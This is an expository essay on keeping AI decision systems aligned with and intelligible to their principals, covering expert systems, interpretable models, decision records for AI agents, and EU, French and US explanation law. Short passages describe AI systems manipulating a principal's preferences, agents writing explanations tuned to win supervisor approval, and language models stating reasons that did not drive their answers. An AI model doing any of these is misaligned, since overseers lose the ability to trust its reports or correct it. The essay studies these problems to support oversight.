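A defensible meaning of staying aligned with the principal is that the evaluation function follows changes in her criteria that she has reached in an acceptable way, and the machine gains nothing by causing any other changes. Keeping the function fixed to the criteria she had when she delegated is less defensible, because anyone who has learned something since then would find it oppressive. So is having it follow whatever her criteria are at the moment, because the machine could then stay aligned by shaping them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise separates legitimate changes of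 mind from those a machine should ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a machine may shift a person's preferences, without judging each change. It compares how those preferences are expected to develop with the machine and under some baseline policy. The difference may not exceed a fixed budget over the whole period, and no single step may shift preferences by more than a set amount. This is more flexible than forbidding influence, and it would stop a rapid conversion like Bob's. But it measures only the size of a change, so it would allow a small harmful shift and could block a large beneficial one. It also depends on the baseline, which nobody can observe directly because the person lives through only one version of events.

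*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares building a user's preferences into training with applying them afterwards to the output of a machine trained to predict accurately. Building them in can change what the machine learns, so applying them afterwards can give better decisions even by the user's own standards. It also makes the criteria easier to revise. For example, a lender that gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default should lend whenever the chance of repayment is above 80%. If it later decides that a default costs it 9, it only has to raise the threshold to 90%, without changing the predictions. A network trained only to accept or refuse loans would have no such threshold to adjust.

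A threshold is easy to revise, because the lender knows what it has changed and why. Revision is harder for a lender that decided to forgive hospital debts after reading a month of refusal letters. If the letters were a fair sample, the lender has learned something about its own criteria and should update the evaluation function to match. If the machine chose which letters to show, the lender would need to know how the machine chose them before treating the new view as its own.

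## Systems built to state their reasons

The lender can find out how a machine chose its letters only if the machine keeps some account of its choices. Engineers have built such machines since the 1970s. Some report the rules they applied or show the curves they learned from data, while others exchange objections with an expert or fill in a form for each decision.

### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

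Researchers at Stanford built the program MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. It stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, many with a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. The program worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could name one and checked whether their conditions held, by applying further rules or asking the doctor.

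Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce part of a consultation. The program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor typed WHY. The program replied that the answer would help it determine the organism's category, and printed Rule 037. In simplified form, the rule applies if the organism:

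- is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test)
- is rod-shaped
- can grow with or without oxygen
- did not infect the patient in hospital

If all four conditions hold, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The program had already established the first three conditions and marked them as such, so the doctor could see that the answer would decide whether the fourth held.

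If the doctor typed WHY again, the program explained the next step in its reasoning, which was that Rule 003 used the category to identify the organism. Typing HOW showed the basis for a conclusion. When the doctor asked how the program had concluded that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027, which had given 0.8 to that possibility and 0.2 to an organism that grows only without oxygen. When the doctor asked where it got the result of the staining test, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

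MYCIN could do this because it kept a history tree, a record of every goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and the clause at which any rule failed. It answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down. The rules were built from about 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate the same rule it had run. Its explanations were therefore faithful for the same reason as the table of loan contributions. The program could also explain why it had not used a fact. If a user asked whether it had considered steroids, it could name the rule that would have used that fact and the clause at which the rule had failed.

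One transcript proves that a program can report its steps on request, but is no evidence that a doctor reading Rule 037 would notice if the rule were wrong.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and soon found a rule he could not understand. As Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled, it told the program not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 7. He knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct. When he later built GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, he found that MYCIN could not have told them either. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, wrote out the missing steps:

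tetracycline in a young child → the drug settles in growing bones → the teeth discolor → this is an undesirable change in the body → do not prescribe it

None of these steps was in the rule base, because the program could choose drugs correctly without them. But a doctor needs them to question the rule. Clancey's earlier account gives the age limit as 8, not 7, and a reader can't tell from the rule which is right. Someone who knows that the drug blackens permanent teeth at least knows what to look up. They can also see the tradeoff in the rule, and might accept stained teeth if no other drug would cure a dangerous infection.

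The doctors who followed such rules often could not justify them either, or did so slowly and tentatively. According to Clancey, experts stop thinking about the intermediate steps because they are the same from one patient to the next.

MYCIN also left the order of its questions unexplained. The program tried rules in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

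According to Clancey, the certainty factors in the causal rules generally mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how much it mattered to consider it when choosing a treatment. The rule for meningitis patients on steroids gives *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.4, and a doctor can't tell how much of that reflects the frequency of *E. coli* and how much the danger of leaving it untreated. The number depends partly on somebody's criteria for weighing those risks, and a hospital could read every rule in the program without finding out whether those criteria match its own.

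Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by fitting each one to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus*, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible. This explanation is more useful to a student than the bare rule, but MYCIN used none of this reasoning and went straight from alcoholism to the bacterium.

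Adding the causal steps to the rules would have closed that gap, but Clancey doubted this would work for diagnosis. Doctors cannot confirm many of the steps directly, and they often work out how an organism entered the body only after identifying it. He also pointed out that an explanation can be useful without being true. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose, an explanation biologists have since shown to be wrong.

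### Swartout's program that records its justifications

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compared programs like MYCIN to a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout worked on an MIT program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. In 1979, medical students and fellows tried the program and asked questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, which it could have answered by translating its code into English. But when one asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose, the experimenter had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

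A programmer must have known this when writing the code, but the code ran correctly without it. Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that writes the program and records the reasons for what it writes. It starts from an abstract goal and two stores of knowledge. One holds facts, for example that digitalis and low potassium each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. The other holds general methods, such as lowering the dose of a drug for patients who are more sensitive to it. XPLAIN combines these into a step that checks the patient's potassium and adjusts the dose, and it can then justify the step by citing the fact and the method it came from. Most of the methods for anticipating sensitivity apply to any drug, so a programmer could reuse them by supplying new facts.

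Swartout rebuilt major parts of the digitalis program in this way. This showed that a program can store and state the reasons for its rules, but its explanations go no deeper than the facts and methods people gave it, which may be wrong. XPLAIN also did not address misunderstandings, and explaining a program's reasoning does not help if the doctor understands its terms differently. One user of the old program, for example, did not know how to answer a question about whether a patient's kidney function was "stable", because it was abnormal but not changing.

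By 1993, Clancey had come to see justifications as design rationales rather than objective proofs that a rule is correct. A rationale, in his view, should record what went wrong when the previous version was used. He wrote that if he had held this view in 1975, he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find patients on whom it failed and to explain why.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

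MYCIN's rules at least came from people who had some reason for them. A model fitted to data can contain patterns that nobody intended. Generalized additive models make these patterns visible by giving each factor its own curve and adding up the results:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. In the loan score, each extra point of debt counted the same, but here the curve for a factor can bend, so ten more years might matter little at 30 and a great deal at 80. Anyone can see how the model uses age by looking at its curve. Some versions also include a few terms for pairs of factors, each of which can be shown as a colored grid.

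*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a pneumonia model. In the 1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, although doctors know that it makes pneumonia more dangerous.

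Pneumonia patients with asthma really did do better than the average patient, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of patients with asthma would die under ordinary treatment, that intensive care reduces this to 8%, and that 11% of other patients die. The records would show death rates of 8% for patients with asthma and 11% for everyone else, so a model that learned them correctly would predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. If a hospital then sent low-risk patients home, those with asthma would lose the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

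The model used deaths among treated patients as a proxy for the danger of going untreated. More records from the same hospitals would not have corrected this. The researchers chose a simpler, less accurate model over the neural network. They could have corrected the error involving asthma, but they were worried about similar errors they could not see.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time a doctor could see the asthma term and change it. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% risk of death, and the asthma term is −0.3, which lowers the risk to 14%. Deleting the term restores the 18%, while replacing it with +0.5 raises the risk to 27%. The doctor has to choose the replacement value from medical knowledge, because the records contain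 too few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. Editing the term after fitting is also safer than removing asthma from the data beforehand, which may cause related factors such as wheezing to take on the same misleading effect.

The curve shows what the model does with asthma but not why. Doctors recognized the error because they already knew that asthma is dangerous, and they might have missed a false pattern in an unfamiliar blood test. The curves also depend on how the model divides credit between related factors. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different ways of fitting additive models can be about equally accurate and still produce different curves. The asthma case is therefore good evidence that readable models can expose a bad proxy, but it gives little reason to think they usually will.

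### Do readable models cost accuracy?

Michie and Johnston thought transparency required giving up some performance, and the pneumonia project did give some up. But Caruana and colleagues found that their additive model ranked patients by risk slightly better than a random forest, a method that combines hundreds of decision trees and is much harder to read. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the additive model assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, compared with 85% for the forest. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued that there is often no such trade-off when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized factors.

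In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on twenty tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. But in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) presented a neural network, trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets, that beat the usual methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A readable model that matches older black boxes may still be less accurate than this network.

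These studies concern tables in which each column already means something. A single pixel of an X-ray does not, so a curve for each pixel would be useless to a doctor. One compromise is to use neural networks to detect meaningful features and a readable model to make the decision from them. The Covid program whose explanation a radiologist refuted worked this way. Its networks estimated the probability of signs such as clouding in the lungs, and a decision tree used those estimates to reach a diagnosis. According to Baskar and colleagues, it predicted about as well as a single network trained for the whole task. But only the tree was readable. It could show that the program had found little clouding, but not why the networks had missed the clouding in the right upper lobe.

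The very simple credit model that Blattner and colleagues tested predicted considerably worse, but it was far more restricted than an additive model. An additive model can use hundreds of factors, but someone reading a curve for each one may not be able to follow the model as a whole.

### Ratify, refute, revise and reject

The radiologist could object to the Covid program's explanation, but the program had no way to respond. Baskar and colleagues designed a protocol in which both the person and the machine can object and revise their positions. It rests on six axioms, which apply the group's three signs of intelligibility (confirming an explanation, refuting it or performing better because of it) in both directions between person and machine.

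A model can use the knowledge people give it and still be unintelligible to them. In one case that Baskar and colleagues discuss, researchers gave chemists' knowledge about molecules to two kinds of neural network. One kind improved on 71 of 73 datasets and the other on 63, so by the performance axiom the knowledge was intelligible to the networks. The chemists still could not understand the resulting models.

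In the protocol, each side sends a prediction, an explanation and one of four tags. Each side picks its tag by comparing the message it has just received with its own view.

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions agree** | Ratify | Revise or refute |
| **Predictions disagree** | Revise or refute | Reject |

When the sides agree on only one of the two, the receiver sends *revise* if it can change its model to match the sender's view, and *refute* if it can't. A session is intelligible for one side if that side sends at least one *ratify* or *revise* and never sends *reject*. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both sides.

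The protocol's definition of intelligibility is stricter than the axioms. The radiologist judged 30 of the Covid program's explanations. Baskar and colleagues count 17 as ratified, 11 as refuted and 2 as rejected, and only the 17 satisfy the definition. The case of the X-ray with the missed clouding counts as intelligible under the axioms because the radiologist refuted the explanation. It does not count under the protocol, because a *refute* tag alone does not show whether the reader understood the explanation and disagreed or could not follow it.

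The radiologist's judgments also show why systems should give reasons as well as answers. All 17 explanations judged sufficient came with correct predictions. Of the other 13, four accompanied correct predictions, five accompanied wrong ones and four accompanied predictions the radiologist was unsure about. A test of accuracy alone would have counted the four correct predictions as successes, although the reasons for them were incomplete or wrong. These are one person's judgments of 30 images, and knowing that a diagnosis was wrong may have made its explanation look worse.

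The strongest evidence for this way of working comes from PEIRS, a much older system that helped a pathologist interpret laboratory results in the early 1990s. For each case, it gave a conclusion and the sequence of rules behind it. If the pathologist disagreed, they supplied a correction, and the program had to change its rules to fit. It grew from about 200 rules to 950 in about 120 working days, and all the additions came from a pathologist with no programming experience. It interpreted around 500 reports a day, and both its conclusion and its reasons were right about 92% of the time. A commercial successor had about 3,000 rules by 2013 and was still interpreting about 8,000 reports a day in 2022.

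These programs satisfied both requirements. The pathologist could read the rules and, by objecting, keep them in line with the pathologist's criteria as new cases arrived. But because the machine always deferred to the pathologist, it would have adopted the pathologist's mistakes too. Baskar and colleagues describe a hypothetical "compliant machine" that revises its output whenever a person objects. Its sessions count as two-way intelligible because the protocol measures whether the two sides reach agreement, not whether they are right.

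That matters more when the machine is a language model, which can produce a fluent explanation for almost any conclusion. In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) ran the protocol with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one experiment, the model diagnosed chest X-rays, and a database of expert reports stood in for the human. In another, it proposed ways to synthesize drug molecules to two chemists. In a typical run, 19 of 20 X-ray sessions were two-way intelligible, as were 19 of 20 with one chemist and 17 of 20 with the other.

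These figures are less impressive than they look. Each objection includes the human side's prediction and explanation, so the model can reach agreement by adopting them. The database could never revise its view, and a second language model judged whether two explanations agreed. Mestha and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which a side meets if it only ratifies or revises, and revises at least once. The model met this standard in 15 of the 20 X-ray sessions, but neither the database nor the chemists ever did. In the chemists' sessions, the model did not have to check a revision against test cases before accepting it, and a person's feedback could be intelligible to the model without improving its performance.

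### Decision records for AI agents

A pathologist can review a program's conclusions one by one, but an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps, makes far more choices than anyone can discuss with it. Programmers had a similar problem before AI, and since 2011 many have kept architecture decision records, short files that explain why a team chose one design over another. *Lore* (2026) notes that these files cover only major decisions and often go out of date, and proposes storing the reasons for smaller choices with each change to the code. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) automatically records a model's assumptions while the model writes a program. In a focus group described in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), software architects said they let AI draft their decision records but insisted on judging the rationale themselves.

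Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, asks what such a record must contain to be more than a formality. He is concerned with explanations that agents produce to win approval. An agent that learns what its supervisor accepts has learned about the supervisor rather than the task. Approval then becomes a proxy, and the error can grow at each level when agents supervise other agents. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been given whatever the content. To tell a decision from a rubber stamp, a third party needs to know what would have changed the decision, so he requires this to be stated for every important choice.

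His format has five parts. The example below, simplified from his own, concerns how a phone app should keep its users logged in.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Options | A: short-lived passes that the app renews automatically. B: long-lived passes. C: a central server that checks every request |
| Recommendation | A |
| Rationale | A suits phone apps. B does more damage if someone steals a pass. C is simplest but suits phone apps poorly |
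| Confidence | Medium to high, because the team has never built the safeguards that A needs |
| Falsifier | Choose C if a security review requires the team to be able to cut off a user at the next request, or if a website replaces the phone app |

The falsifier, a counterfactual explanation that the agent writes down when it makes the choice, is the part that most often goes wrong. When Lumbroso's project checked ten falsifiers from its own work, all ten described the consequences of being wrong, such as a week spent moving users to another system, instead of what would show that the choice was wrong. Even his published login example initially relied on how often users would have to log in again, which did not distinguish A from C.

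### Predicting an agent from its record

Lumbroso proposes a *reconstruction test* to find out whether a record describes what the agent would do. A second reader, who took no part in the task, sees only the record and predicts whether a stated change would alter the choice. The tester then gives the original instructions to the same version of the same model twice, once as they were and once with the change. The model does not see the record either time. For the login example, Lumbroso suggests four changes:

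| Change to the task | Prediction from the record |
|---|---|
| The security review requires immediate cut-off | The choice switches to C |
| The team adds a website alongside the phone app | The choice is open again |
| The team has built the safeguards before | The choice stays at A, with more confidence |
| The app gets a new color scheme | The choice stays at A |

If the security requirement doesn't change the choice, the falsifier may have played no real part in the decision, or the model may have found a way to add the missing check to A. If the new color scheme changes the choice, the agent may have relied on something it left out of the record, or its choices may be unstable. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the record is false.

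A match shows that the model's choice could be predicted from the record, but that does not prove the record is faithful either. Any competent programmer might have predicted, without reading the record, that a requirement for immediate cut-off would favor C. Lumbroso accepts that measuring the value of records would require a comparison with readers who see only the finished work and the evidence for it. Nobody has made that comparison yet, and he has not run the reconstruction test on any of his cases, although his project has more than a thousand records.

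His evidence so far consists mainly of three self-reported episodes in which he delegated work to AI: a navigation strip for his lecture slides, a mobile app, and the initial design of a software project. He offers them as illustrations, with no comparison group, and notes that a skilled person working with a capable model might have done as well without the records. He could check whether the app served his purposes, but he could only read and question the reasons for its technical choices, not verify them.

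A fourth case is public, though it involves a tool for freeing disk space that Lumbroso maintains. A draft record recommended turning one of the tool's options off by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had already been off by default since 2022. Both the mistake and the correction remain in the record. The collaborator had something definite to check because the reason was stated, but one example can't show that they would have missed the error otherwise.

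### What other records can prove

Other systems proposed in 2026 make parts of a record easier to verify. *Brain API* (2026) describes a control layer that ranks the possible ways for an agent to carry out a request and checks them against a policy. In its evaluation, the system's records were enough to answer all six of an auditor's questions, while an ordinary log of approvals and refusals was enough to answer two. The questions favored the new system, since two concerned alternatives that an ordinary checker never sees. This result is less informative than the fact that an auditor can use the record to find the highest-ranked option that passed the policy and confirm that the system chose it. That check proves that the choice followed from the ranking, but not that the ranking reflected the principal's criteria.

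*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) counts a robot's decision as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and a rationale. A robot that logged the same rationale every time could still meet this standard, but it would fail Lumbroso's test because a reader could not use the rationale to predict its behavior. Security measures do not solve this problem. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a record can be provably unaltered and still be false, or omit an event that someone suppressed.

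*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool use, rejected plans and reasoning. Software can record tool use without relying on the agent's report, but the stated reasons come from the agent itself, and language models sometimes give reasons that had no effect on their answers. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) therefore argues that stated reasons should count as evidence only when they are tied to something outside the agent, such as a logged check that a limit was respected.

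*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) applies this to trading. In its running example, an agent places an order on day 5, stating that an upgrade "signals upside" and that it is 90% confident. A supervisor who saw only this plausible reason might approve it. But the record also shows what the agent had retrieved, and on day 9 a reviewer finds that the order relied on a headline the news feed had never carried. To find out whether the headline made the difference, the reviewer would have to rerun the same version of the model without the headline and see whether it still placed the order.

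## What courts and statutes require of an explanation

A trading firm can rerun its own model to test a stated reason, but a person refused a loan or a phone contract has no access to the company's model and usually needs a legal right to learn anything about it.

### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The EU's highest court ruled on the dispute in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025).

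CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only if a contract requires them, the law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on contract or consent, the person can give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

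Dun & Bradstreet had supplied only the score, and the operator had refused the contract. But in a 2023 case about the German scoring company SCHUFA, the same court had held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its logic to CK, and the company objected that the logic was a trade secret. In October 2019, an Austrian federal court found that the company had broken the law. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, which did not let her understand how it had reached her score. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but refused because it thought the company had already done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative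 court.

That court saw clear signs that the company's account was false. According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
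- the formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that all this was true, so the company would have to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

CK's case also shows that a legal right to an explanation does not guarantee that a company will give one. She won a final judgment in 2019 and was still in court over the explanation more than five years later. Statutes and judgments are good evidence of the standard a society demands, but they cannot show how many companies meet it or whether an explanation that meets it helps the person who receives it.

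### What the company must explain

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. It reasoned that a right to contest a decision protects people poorly if they cannot understand the reasons for it. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the complexity of a company's system does not excuse the company from providing one.

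Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A lender with a three-term loan score could probably still hand over the formula, since most people could follow it. But a company that sent a customer the millions of numbers in a neural network would have disclosed the whole model without explaining its decision. Michie and Johnston had made the same point about a chess program that prints a million positions.

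Because of the word "actually", the explanation must be faithful, not just plausible. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the equal weighting it described, the company has to explain how it reached the real result.

The Court of Justice also suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, one that told CK how far different data would have changed the result. For example, she might learn that the company would have approved her for the phone contract if she had been ten years older or had lived in another district. Even if she could not act on this, she would have something definite to contest.

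A counterfactual may still not explain the procedure and principles behind a decision. One company might reject CK because it scores addresses directly, and another because it confused her with a neighbor. Both would have approved her at another address, so the same counterfactual would be true in each case, but her complaints against the two companies would be quite different.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the explanation must contain enough for CK to verify it herself. The Court of Justice replied that another part of Article 15 lets her check whether the data about her are correct, but it did not adopt the expert's list or require the company to show her other people's scores. An explanation short enough for her to understand will often leave out what she would need to check it. If she suspects it is false, she will usually need a regulator or a judge to compare it with the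 system.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a country cannot decide this question in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or court. The regulator or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see, but it should not withhold everything.

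This arrangement lets someone outside the company check the explanation against the system, but it takes time and expertise. The Vienna court needed an expert to decide what an explanation should contain, in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. Few people will pursue a case that far after a company refuses them a phone contract.

### The French rule on algorithms that rewrite themselves

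France's Conseil constitutionnel, which can review laws before they take effect, had considered a related question in 2018. A group of senators challenged a law that let public authorities make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. They argued that some algorithms learn and can revise the rules they apply, so an authority that used one would not know which rules had produced a given decision, and nobody could publish those rules beforehand.

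France's Constitutional Council upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018), on the understanding that the authority sets the rules and criteria in advance. The authority must state that it used an algorithm and describe the algorithm's main characteristics to anyone affected who asks. The authority cannot decide an appeal by algorithm alone. An algorithm that uses sensitive data, such as data on health or political opinions, cannot be the sole basis for a decision.

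The council also required the authority to keep control of the algorithm and of how it evolves ("la maîtrise du traitement algorithmique et de ses évolutions"), so that the authority can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to her case. The council concluded that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for such a decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

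The condition connects intelligibility with alignment more directly than the EU judgment does. An official who does not know that the weights changed overnight cannot explain this morning's decision or know whether the new weights still reflect the authority's criteria. Wiener's checkers program would not meet the condition unless somebody approved each new set of weights.

A public authority can still use machine learning if it approves each new version. But the decision does not specify what approval involves, and an official could approve a neural network because it scored well on a test without being able to say how it would treat a particular person. Controlling changes to the algorithm also does not address changes in the world or in the authority's criteria.

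The French and European rules differ on secrecy. In France, if an authority cannot disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not let the algorithm decide alone. Under the GDPR, a company in the same position can keep using the system and argue before a regulator or court about what to disclose. The French rule gives the authority a strong reason to choose a system it can explain, but the rule covers only administrative decisions, so it would not have helped CK.

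### Article 86 of the AI Act

CK's right applies to decisions that a machine makes alone. A bank might instead have an employee look at the score, consider the file for a minute and sign the refusal. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk, also covers many decisions made this way.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when an organization bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as those used to assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide on public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure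 are exempt, and other laws may create further exceptions. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

Explaining a system's role is different from explaining its logic. An employee could truthfully say that the score counted for half of the decision and that the applicant's income was too low, but the applicant would still not know why the score was poor. The courts will have to decide how much of the system's reasoning falls under the "main elements".

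It is also uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed much of the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. For the systems in Annex III, the regulation delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027. It does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, every provision without its own date has applied since 2 August 2026, including, on paper, Article 86.

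Two other provisions cast doubt on whether someone could rely on it today. Article 6 classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, but it is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that no system has that status yet. An applicant could reply that the annex itself identifies the systems clearly enough.

Article 111 is the more serious obstacle. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules apply, the Act binds the organizations that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly from that date onward. This applies to every such system in use in December 2026. The grace period covers all "operators", which under the Act include organizations that use a system, although an applicant could object that the regulation justifies it mainly by the needs of suppliers. The better reading is therefore that Article 86 is in force but that people will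 rarely be able to use it before December 2027.

Some may have to wait much longer, because a private lender that never significantly changes its system has no deadline. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), notes that further units of the same model can also stay on sale without new obligations as long as the design is unchanged. These rules give lenders a reason to keep an old evaluation function even after their criteria or the economy have changed.

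### The proposed change to Article 22

The GDPR's Article 22 remains the more useful provision for now, but it may change as well. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package that the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* summarizes. The amendment would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

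In *Assessment of the first draft* (EDRi, 2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a draft from the member states that appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed on their common position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). For its *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb analyzed more than 1,000 of the changes that members of the European Parliament have proposed. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes to the GDPR as planned. Article 22 therefore keeps its original wording until Parliament and the member states agree on a new one.

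### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Americans have had a right to reasons for a credit refusal since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The right applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

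Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan, but need not explain why the factor counted against her. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

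Any applicant below the threshold could have gained points on several factors, so the lender needs a way to pick the principal ones. The commentary accepts two methods, along with others that give similar results. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In both cases, the reasons are the factors on which she fell furthest below the average. The two methods can disagree, as they would for the applicant with a loan score of 9 if the averages were these:

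| | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | +9 | +10 | +13 |
| Income stability | +8 | +6 | +7 |
| Debt | −8 | −5 | −7 |

The applicant lost the most points on debt when compared with people who narrowly passed (3 points behind), but on her repayment record when compared with all applicants (4 points behind). A lender could truthfully give either as the main reason, and she would never see which comparison it had chosen.

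The American duty is narrower than the European one because it requires a lender to name the factors behind a refusal but not to explain the procedure. It is also much easier to fulfil at scale, since a lender can generate the reasons automatically for every refusal without waiting for a request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's November 2025 proposal to revise Regulation B dealt with discrimination rules and did not change the notice of reasons.

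### Why anyone is owed a reason

Legal duties to explain usually rest on the interests of the person affected, who may want to correct a mistake or do better next time. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues for a different basis in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. In his view, power over people is normally permissible only if those who hold it have the authority to use it and follow legitimate procedures, and if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that both conditions hold. If the powerful rely on a computer system they cannot explain, nobody else can determine this.

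On this argument, decision-makers owe the explanation to the whole community. A benefits office might use a scoring system that is lawful and fair, and every claimant might be satisfied with the result. The office would still owe the public an explanation, because otherwise people could not tell its system from one whose unfairness nobody had discovered yet.

The public can judge Thompson's chess table by its results, but benefits decisions have no agreed definition of success. Even if statistics showed that an office paid roughly the right number of people, it might still have refused some applicants for reasons the law forbids. Lazar's argument is strongest for public bodies and companies with great power over people's lives, and weaker for a company whose customers can easily go elsewhere.

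Katherine Strandburg, a law professor at New York University, points out in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) that large organizations divide the work of deciding. Some people set the criteria, others build a tool to apply them, and others use the tool on individual cases. These groups need to explain things to one another. The people who set the criteria have to know what the tool measures and hear from the staff who use it when the tool handles a case badly.

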